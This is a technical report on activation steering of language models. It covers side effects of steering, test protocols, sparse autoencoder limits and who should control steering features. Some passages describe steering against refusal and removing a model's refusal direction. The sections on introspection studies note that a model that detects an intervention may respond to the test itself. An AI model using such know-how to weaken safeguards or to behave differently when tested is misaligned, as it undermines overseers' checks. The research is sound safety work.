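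| Push at z2 | Formality reading at z2 | z3 | Final formality reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | (1.49, 1.28) | 1.49 |
| (1, 0) | 2.3 | (2.39, 1.28) | 2.39 |
| (0, 4.5) | 1.3 | (2.39, 4.88) | 2.39 |
| (−1, 9) | 0.3 | (2.39, 8.48) | 2.39 |

The push (0, 4.5) leaves the reading at z2 unchanged, and (−1, 9) lowers it. All three pushes still raise the final reading by 0.9, because they differ only by multiples of (−1, 4.5), which changes the final reading by −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 after the last layer.

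Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that real models are in the same position.

1. The logits depend smoothly on the activation, so a small push αv changes them by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits.
2. The prompts vary enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and J is not zero, so steering can affect the output.
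3. J has a null space, which means that there is some nonzero direction n with Jn = 0.
4. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, so v and v + n change the logits equally at every strength.
5. The same holds for v + βn with any number β, so infinitely many vectors fit the same outputs.

Steps 4 and 5 are plain algebra. The linear approximation and the null space are the doubtful parts. The approximation's error grows with α², so the proof doesn't cover strong pushes.

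The matrix J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. With about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand entries, it can have full rank, in which case it has no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this and rely on a weaker property: many directions have only a small effect on the output. A long enough push along such a direction would still change the output noticeably.

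The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so n has to lie in its null space for every prompt. Suppose the last layer of the toy network multiplies the second number by 0.1 instead of 0.2 on another prompt. The push (1, 0) still raises formality by 0.9, but (0, 4.5) now raises it by only 0.45. Each additional prompt can rule out more candidates this way.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts. They counted about 60 active directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so this method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's directions as inert regardless of how the model worked. Later layers may also be very sensitive to a direction along which activations rarely vary. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether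 their estimate matches the null space of J.

### Testing the argument on two models

In the same study, researchers steered both models at a middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and used classifiers to score the replies. They compared each steering vector v with v plus a random perpendicular direction, using Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation). They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

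Across ten random directions, the average effect size d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With 100 replies in each group, two identical treatments would give about 0.11 by chance, so adding a random direction barely changed the classifiers' scores. In a test with 50 directions, the average rose to between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

When the extra push was as long as v, it moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as v had. Vectors that are equivalent by the proof's definition would give identical logits.

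The researchers point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding the perpendicular push did. This is expected from the geometry, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it is a change about √2 times as long as v. In a network equally sensitive to all directions, the push's effect divided by the replacement's effect would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The measured ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, which give no sign of a null space. In Llama they were 0.47 to 0.68.

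A second comparison was between the difference of means and the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19.

These values measure the difference between two steered groups, not between steered and unsteered text. If the unsteered score is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20, d is 0.1 whether the two vectors raise the score to 0.80 and 0.78 or move it to 0.52 and 0.50, but the vectors have little effect in the second case. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted the traits, but their tables list only the differences between vectors, and the absolute scores appear only as curves. A designer who repeats the experiment should report both steered scores beside the unsteered one.

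The sentiment result needs this check most. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the calculation could just as well have returned the opposite vector, which would have had the opposite effect under the linear approximation. If the component v raised sentiment as much as the difference of means did, steering with −v should lower sentiment by about as much. If steering with −v changes little, the two vectors probably had similar effects only because both effects were weak.

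The largest differences came from a test on several types of prompt, in which d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but more variation should make d smaller because it increases the standard deviation.

The experiments therefore do not establish how many vectors are interchangeable. The theoretical point holds in a weaker form, which is that a vector can produce the right behaviour even if the model does not normally use that vector to produce it.

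### Evidence that narrows the choice

Pushing along either of two directions can produce the same final reading, but removing each quantity in turn can show a difference between them. In the toy run, setting the first number at z2 to zero cuts the final reading from 1.49 to 0.32, while setting the second to zero cuts it only to 1.17, so most of the formality in this run passes through the first number. Another test is to compare the pushed activations with their natural range. The push (0, 4.5) raises the second number to 6.1, and if ordinary text never takes it above 3, the model does not normally become formal that way.

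A swap tests whether one direction accounts for the whole effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a swap while studying whether models can detect steering. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It reported some concepts often and others rarely. The researchers took the difference between the average vectors of these two groups as a candidate for the direction that makes a concept detectable.

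They then exchanged parts of the vectors between the groups.

| Vectors | Often reported concepts: detection | Seldom reported concepts: detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Reading along the candidate direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything except that reading exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Exchanging the readings and exchanging the rest of the vector had similar effects, so the candidate direction and the rest of the vector each carry part of the effect. If the direction carried all of it, exchanging the readings would have reversed the two detection rates, and exchanging the rest would have changed nothing. A designer can run the same test on a formality vector by exchanging readings between formal and informal runs.

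### How much else changes

In the toy network, the pushes (1, 0) and (0, 4.5) give the same formality, but the second number is 1.28 after the first push and 4.88 after the second. If that number affects anything a reader cares about, the pushes have different off-target effects. The same happens in real models. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used two methods to stop Llama-3.1-8B from inventing facts, and both worked about equally well. However, one also made the model more faithful to documents in its prompt, while the other made it less faithful.

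Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped such effects more systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, initiative and refusal, and extracted a difference-of-means vector for each one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for. They applied each of these at five strengths that left the text intact, using 96 prompts that included coding problems, angry complaints and requests bordering on harmful. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

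A significant side effect appeared in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, depending on the model, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

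One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A control labelled "initiative" therefore partly controls how much the model explains. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so word count alone does not explain the pattern. These results all depend on the judge's scores. A second judge agreed closely, but blind human ratings reproduced the original judge's ordering for only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

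### Why similar directions are a poor warning

A low cosine similarity between a new steering vector and a safety-related one is weak evidence that the two won't interfere, though designers sometimes rely on it. Ong and colleagues found that even the best variant of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal.

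The cosine between two directions is symmetric, but side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the toy network, the directions for the second number and formality have a cosine of zero, yet pushing the second number raises formality, while pushing formality leaves the second number unchanged.

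The later layers cause this asymmetry, so a useful forecast has to include them. Ong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers downstream from the activation at the steered layer, using only unsteered text. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

W is a rough model of the dynamics between the two layers. Leaving it out and computing r·v instead made the forecasts worse in all six comparisons. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method predicted the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

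The forecast rankings of side effects correlated with the measured rankings at 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements on different prompts correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. A simple list of the behaviours that steering usually disturbs identified the largest effects better than the forecasts did. A designer can use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but still has to run the tests.

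### Side effects on safety

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three models with 18 datasets. They steered the models to refuse less, invent less or show less bias, and measured the effect on everything else. The main score is

entanglement = √(average of squared changes on the other datasets)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is 10.

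Scores for social behaviours, including sycophancy and preference for particular brands, worsened most, with one falling by 76%. Steering against refusal lowered scores for commonsense moral judgment by up to 26%. Steering to reduce invented facts shifted one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so a designer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed nearly all of these effects.

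Two precautions reduced side effects. The first, part of the standard set-up, was to exclude any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which applies the push only when a prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. It suppressed refusal as strongly as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the test questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the push was active when it should have been off.

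### A test protocol

The designer fixes the layer, the strength and the acceptable side effects before the final test.

Random directions show what any disturbance of the same size would do. They should have the same length as the steering vector, and the designer should add them at the same layer and tokens. With 19 random directions, a useless vector has a one in twenty chance of beating them all. If the control contains trained parts, the designer should retrain those parts for each random direction, since trained coefficients like those of Hsu and colleagues can make even a meaningless direction work.

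Tests of unrelated abilities should cover general knowledge, reasoning, social behaviour and safety. Siu and colleagues' reasoning tests showed small changes, but Activation-LQR lowered the general knowledge scores of the largest models, so knowledge benchmarks are still necessary. For rare harms, the number of prompts matters more than the average score. If none of 100 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 1,000 is harmful, it could be as high as about 0.3%.

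Fluency and relevance need separate scores, because a reply can be fluent but irrelevant. Bas and Novak found an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. Their average covers all trials, so it may include steering strengths that no operator would choose. A designer should compare prompting with steering at the strength intended for use.

Held-out prompts should differ in topic and task type, and they should include some on which each behaviour could appear. For example, testers can't detect a change in refusals using only recipe requests. Results for each type of prompt matter as much as the average, because a side effect that occurs only in emotional support could have little effect on an average that includes thousands of coding questions.

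Long outputs need a separate score for each stretch of text, such as each block of 200 tokens, because the control's effect can build up or fade as the text grows. An average over the whole output would hide that change.

If operators can use several controls at once, the designer has to test them together. Controls can interfere with each other even when their vectors are perpendicular, as shown in work by Bhandari and colleagues that Ong and colleagues cite. In the toy network, the formality push alone raises formality by 0.9, but the perpendicular pushes (1, 0) and (0, 1) together raise it by 1.1. Ten controls make 45 pairs, which a designer can test at one or two settings each. For larger combinations, it is more practical to test only the ones operators use.

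### When a model returns to the question

Long outputs matter partly because a model may stop following the control partway through. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every token, they added a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They excluded the 100 features most active in each question's normal answers, and set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B openly corrected itself in 3.8% of steered runs.

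A judge model counted a new attempt only if the text contained an explicit restart. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 runs and improved its answer in about half of those, or 3.8% of all runs. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 runs without steering.

The model might have restarted because it detected the steering, or only because it read its own off-topic text. To find out, the researchers had an unsteered copy of the model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies. The copy corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about 50% of its corrections improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful recovery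 less likely.

They then asked why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continues. In 447 such episodes, they compared the text after the correction with two other steered continuations.

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| After an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

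On-topic text alone accounts for only about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may provide stronger context, or that the act of correcting may activate other mechanisms in the model. Selection may also contribute, because they chose episodes in which the model had recovered, but the matched passages were not guaranteed to lead to a good continuation.

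The role of the 26 features linked to self-correction is better established. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity gave 4.2%. On 20 new questions, successful corrections fell only from about 12 in 239 runs to 9 in 238, which are too few to confirm the effect.

The mechanism might also undo useful steering, as the model has no evident way to tell a helpful push from a harmful one. The experiment doesn't show this happening, because its pushes were irrelevant to the question and strong enough to ruin the first attempt. A formality control would leave the answer on topic, so the model would have little to correct. The authors leave steering for safety as an open question.

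Instructions in the prompt could make the conflict more common. When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of runs. A designer should test a control with the system prompt the product will use. Gradual returns to the question are harder to count than explicit restarts. The researchers tried a broader judge for these but dropped it because it gave much higher scores than a human rater did.

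### Whether models notice an intervention

Self-correction does not show that a model can detect steering. Lindsey (2026) tested for detection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by telling Claude models that "thoughts" might be injected into their activations and asking whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one case, the injected concept was text in capital letters, and the model described something related to loudness or shouting.

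The model's output mentioned the injection before its text could have revealed the concept, so the model was not inferring the answer from that text. Steering a model towards the word "bread" could make it produce "bread", but would not obviously make it answer that something unusual was present. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that other details in the answers may be made up.

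*Latent Introspection* (2026) more strictly separates detecting an injection from reading steered text. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it was generating no text, then asked it about the injections afterwards. They report that models can detect such injections.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The finished model made no false reports in the standard test. At a moderate injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections. Removing its refusal direction raised this to 63.8%, but it then made false reports in 7.3% of runs without an injection. Training a model to decline certain questions, such as whether it has thoughts, may therefore make it report fewer of the injections it can detect,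 so a "no" from a steered model is weak evidence that it did not detect the intervention.

A model can detect steering without resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training models to report steering. The trained models detected up to 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from training, and made no false reports on runs without steering. But on a set of factual questions, steering affected them 4 to 25 percentage points more than before the training. Detection still matters to a tester because a model that detects an intervention might respond to the test itself as well as to the intended change.

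### Acceptance checklist

| Check | Accept the control if |
|---|---|
| Effect | The behaviour rises along the whole dial on held-out prompts, and by more than with any of 19 random directions |
| Reversal | A negative push lowers the behaviour, where it can still fall |
| Side effects | Every change stays within a limit set in advance, with enough prompts to detect a larger one |
| Quality | Fluency, relevance and knowledge stay above their agreed minimums |
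| Long replies | The effect is still at the chosen level in the last stretch, without restarts |
| Combinations | The control passes the same limits beside the other controls in use |
| Model's own direction, if claimed | Removing the direction weakens the natural behaviour more than removing random ones, and a swap transfers most of the effect |
| Label | The name includes any side effect that the designer has decided to accept |

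## What cannot be steered when a model is opaque

A steering control needs activations that the operator can change and a direction to change them along. For many models and behaviours, one of these is missing. The provider of a closed model runs it on its own servers and returns only text, so customers cannot reach the activations. A researcher who downloads an open model can read every number in it but may not know which direction corresponds to a given behaviour. Such a direction may not exist if the network spreads the computation over many layers and tokens or carries it out differently for different inputs.

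These obstacles need different remedies. A provider can grant access in a day, but finding directions takes research. If the network has no compact variable for a behaviour, neither access nor research will produce a simple control for it.

Access also depends on who is using the model. Customers cannot change Claude's activations, but Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate demonstration, and Lindsey steered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to test whether the models could detect the steering.

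### What a prompt can replace

An operator without access to a model's internals can still steer it with a prompt, often with little loss of control. On AxBench, a good prompt scored higher than any of the steering vectors. The model's own layers turn the request into behaviour, so the operator doesn't need to know which internal directions are involved.

A prompt does not measure the model's internal state, so an operator cannot use one to set a target or trigger an alarm. A tester who can only prompt the model also cannot remove a direction from its activations to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

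A prompt also gives coarser control over strength than setting a feature's value directly, especially for qualities with no natural unit. A developer can ask for fifty words or two hundred, but can adjust warmth only in a few rough steps, with adverbs like "slightly" and "very". *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, overstates the contrast when it argues that a developer who wants shorter replies can only ask for concision or not ask, whereas a feature can take any value. Goodfire still advised developers to write a careful system prompt as well, and to fine-tune the model if it lacked the necessary knowledge.

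### Changing the output probabilities

If the provider lets customers adjust the logits, an operator can steer the choice of words without touching the activations. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, built such a control, called SWAI, from word counts. They collect texts with and without the wanted style and give every token a score:

score = (log-odds in the target texts − log-odds in the other texts) / standard error

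The standard error is about √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the token's slightly smoothed counts in the two groups. Suppose the target texts contain 10,000 tokens and the others 20,000. A token that appears 40 times in the target texts and 10 times in the others scores about 5.9. A token that appears 4 times in the target texts and once in the others has the same ratio but scores only 1.9, because a difference based on so few occurrences could easily be chance.

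As the model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most probable next tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against all other tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the 50 tokens had a combined probability of 20%, it rises to 53%. A token outside the top 100 gets no bonus, however typical it is of the style, because it probably doesn't fit the sentence.

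An and colleagues tested the method on two open Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models had to write at one of three reading levels or one of three politeness levels, and GPT-4o judged each text's level. GeDi and DExperts are earlier logit methods that need additional trained models. The results for the larger model were as follows.

| Measure | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
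|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, accuracy | 37.1% | 39.0% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level, perplexity | 12.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Politeness, accuracy | 56.7% | 22.1% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Politeness, perplexity | 18.6 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 25.9 |

On average, three human readers identified the intended reading level in 71% of SWAI's texts, a lower rate than GPT-4o's but far above the 33% expected from guessing. The word scores matter, since shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the scores for advanced texts when asking for elementary ones lowered it from 91.7% to 9.5%. As with a steering vector, an intermediate strength worked best. Accuracy was 64.7% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and fell at 2.0 and 2.5.

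The comparison with prompting is much less informative because both Llama models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. It is therefore not surprising that a prompt did little better than guessing on reading level. Commercial chat models have that training, so SWAI's lead over a prompt would probably be much smaller with them.

Results on toxicity were weaker. The judge found the requested toxicity in only 38.5% of the SWAI texts that should have had it, compared with 0.5% for prompting. DExperts had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than SWAI (0.585 against 0.552). But the paper seems to calculate the two scores differently, because SWAI's is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall and the DExperts score is not. It is therefore unclear which method did better.

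A change to the logits acts after the last layer, so no later layer can distort it, and it affects later tokens only through the text already generated. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering the activations has exactly the same effect as adding a multiple of each token's log-odds to its logit. A logit control could therefore replace a steering vector for a concept that amounts to a list of words. It cannot replace one for truthfulness, because whether "yes" is the right answer depends on the question.

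SWAI also needs the 100 most likely tokens at every step, and An and colleagues did not test it on a closed model. If a provider accepts only one fixed list of adjustments for a whole reply, a customer can favour typical words throughout but can't adapt the list to the sentence being written.

### A control that the provider offers

A provider can also give customers ready-made controls over the activations, as Goodfire did with open models from Meta. In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a chat interface for Llama-3-8B in which users could turn labelled features up or down. Three months later, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted programming interface for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users could describe a behaviour in a short prompt, and the service would suggest which features to adjust and by how much.

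Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* gives an example in which turning up a style feature also introduced factual errors. The researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the reply had a few touches of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, the galaxy's size was wrong but most other facts were still correct. At 1, many facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Another language model, which scored the replies for coherence and pirate style, still gave the reply at 1.4 a high score, so a user who relied on that score would have set the strength too high.

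In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its posts about the service: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." It gave no reason in the notice. Myra Deng, the company's head of product, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that steering with the first interface "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", and that the team had started over. This agrees with the AxBench results. She was explaining how Goodfire chooses its research problems, however, and in that answer she did not connect the shortfall with the withdrawal.

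Customers who build a product on a hosted control lose that control when the provider ends the service. Goodfire's users had an alternative because the company had released the dictionaries a year earlier (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Anyone with suitable hardware can run them alongside the public Llama weights. Customers of a closed model could not do this, because they would have neither the weights nor the activations.

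### What a dictionary leaves out

An operator can have access to a model's activations without knowing what they mean. Even a sparse autoencoder with thousands of labelled features leaves part of each activation unreconstructed, an error called ε. When a user changed a feature in Goodfire's first interface, the software rebuilt the activation with the new value and added the old ε back. This preserves information that the autoencoder missed, but no feature setting can change that information.

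Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has only two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no offset. The features' values are 3 and 4, and the remainder ε is (0, 0, 2). If the third number represents irony, the user can't find irony by searching the feature labels and can't change it by setting the features, because the third number stays 2 whatever values they choose.

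A designer who suspects such a gap can find the third direction without the dictionary, by collecting ironic and plain texts and taking the difference between their mean activations. The gap is more serious when nobody has thought of the behaviour, because nobody will collect examples of it.

Researchers call the missing part dark matter, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures under this name measure different things and are not interchangeable. For the three dictionaries that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the survey lists at least 65% of the variance as explained, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Larger dictionaries leave less, but in published fits the error follows a curve of this form:

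error = A × width^(−B) + C

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, while C stays the same. Nobody has established where C comes from. It could come from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, or from faults in the training.

The usual score, the share of variance explained, can also make a dictionary look far more complete than it is. In the middle layers of many models, a few entries of the activation reach very large values, so almost all the variance lies along a single direction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still scores 99.97%.

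*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoder dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models measured, the share missed outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

They also trained each dictionary several times from different random starting values and looked at the 50 features whose removal harmed the model's predictions most. In five of the ten models, 43.5 to 48 of these 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because several features together rebuild the dominant direction, and each also points partly in some other direction. These other parts cancel out when all the features are present, so removing one leaves the others unbalanced and badly harms the predictions.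 A designer who picks a feature for a control because its removal has a large effect may therefore pick one that would not appear if the dictionary were trained again.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of all features in the dictionaries did. So two designers who train dictionaries on the same model will still get partly different sets of controls.

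A dictionary that reconstructs better does not necessarily steer better. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical data. All of them steered the model better than random directions of the same length, but reconstruction quality did not predict which one steered it best.

A dictionary can also merge two concepts into one control, so the operator cannot adjust them separately. If every formal text in the training data is also impersonal, and to the same degree, one combined direction reconstructs the activations as well as two separate ones and uses fewer features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

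Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on web text worked less well for chat. It suggested that many features that set the style of a reply are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text does not contain.

### When there is no compact variable

Goodfire's researchers also found that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. They conjecture that the network builds up some concepts over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of each such concept.

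For example, suppose a concept's reading at the output is 10, of which 4 is already present at the steered layer and 6 is computed by later layers from other information. Setting the reading to zero at the steered layer still leaves 6 at the output. A designer who knows this can steer at several layers, but first has to find the concept's direction in each.

The researchers often found several features that were active on similar inputs. Turning up one of them was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down more than one. They suggest that later layers may restore a single feature that has been turned off, but they did not test this.

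Two earlier results are also evidence against a single compact variable. McCoy and colleagues had to edit every affected token to move a word reliably. In Heyman and Vandeputte's work, one direction was apparently too simple for several kinds of formatting instruction.

Hallucination may be a behaviour of this kind. A model can make a false statement because it lacks the knowledge, misreads the question or tends to agree with the user, and a network need not represent these causes as one quantity. In the Latent Space interview, Deng described finding some internal signs of uncertainty and of attempts to please the user, which Goodfire was using to detect hallucinations. She also said that classifiers trained directly on activations had often detected unwanted behaviours better than classifiers trained on a dictionary's features. A detector can combine many weak signals, but changing any one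 of them might not stop the false statements.

A search for a compact variable can fail even when the network has one. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the share of fears they could steer from 10.3% to 74.5% by taking activations from a different token. It is reasonable to conclude that the network lacks the variable only after several layers, tokens and extraction methods have failed on clean examples. Even a vector that produces the behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses.

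If one direction is not enough, the designer can train an intervention that changes several at once, which did better than single directions on AxBench. The other choices are to prompt the model, fine-tune it, or train a network with the control built in.

### How large the steered models are

Many of the steering experiments described so far used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Skifstad and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion, and three other groups used models with up to 70 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than most single graphics cards can hold. The software then has to divide each layer among several cards, and a steering tool written for one card may not work.

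In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) built a system that adds a scaled steering vector, αv, to the output of the attention step while the model runs across four GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power. The models' preference for the target answer rose steadily with α, with an average slope of 0.702. The models only chose between the letters A and B, so these results give little evidence of how well the system steers free text.

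Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes steering a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is open and has about a trillion parameters. The engineers collected activations for 3 billion tokens overnight and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The activations took up 33 terabytes after compression. The engineers could then turn features up or down while the model was generating its reasoning.

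Mark Bissell, a Goodfire engineer, demonstrated the technique for Latent Space. While the model searched a large codebase for a bug, he turned on a feature for Gen Z slang. The style of its reasoning and answers changed, and it kept using its software tools. Bissell said the demonstration was hastily assembled and fragile, and Goodfire's post contains no success rates or measurements of side effects. The demonstration is good evidence that the engineering problem can be solved, but not that the controls are reliable at that size. The largest language models with measured steering results in this report have 70 billion parameters, apart from Claude, whose size Anthropic has not published.

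### Who should hold the controls

Access that lets an operator strengthen a safeguard can also let them weaken it. For this reason, Goodfire filtered out features linked to harmful content before it launched Ember, and let safety researchers apply for access to them. It removed about 30% of the features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model, though both figures include features that were never active.

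There is a strong case for giving customers controls over tone and length, provided the company has tested their range. A mistake there usually does little harm, and customers know best what they want. Controls that affect safeguards should stay with the provider, which can test them against the whole system and is responsible for the result. But outsiders who see only text cannot check whether such a control changes the quantity its label names, so some independent researchers also need access to the activations. With open weights, the developer decides who gets these controls only once, when it publishes the model.
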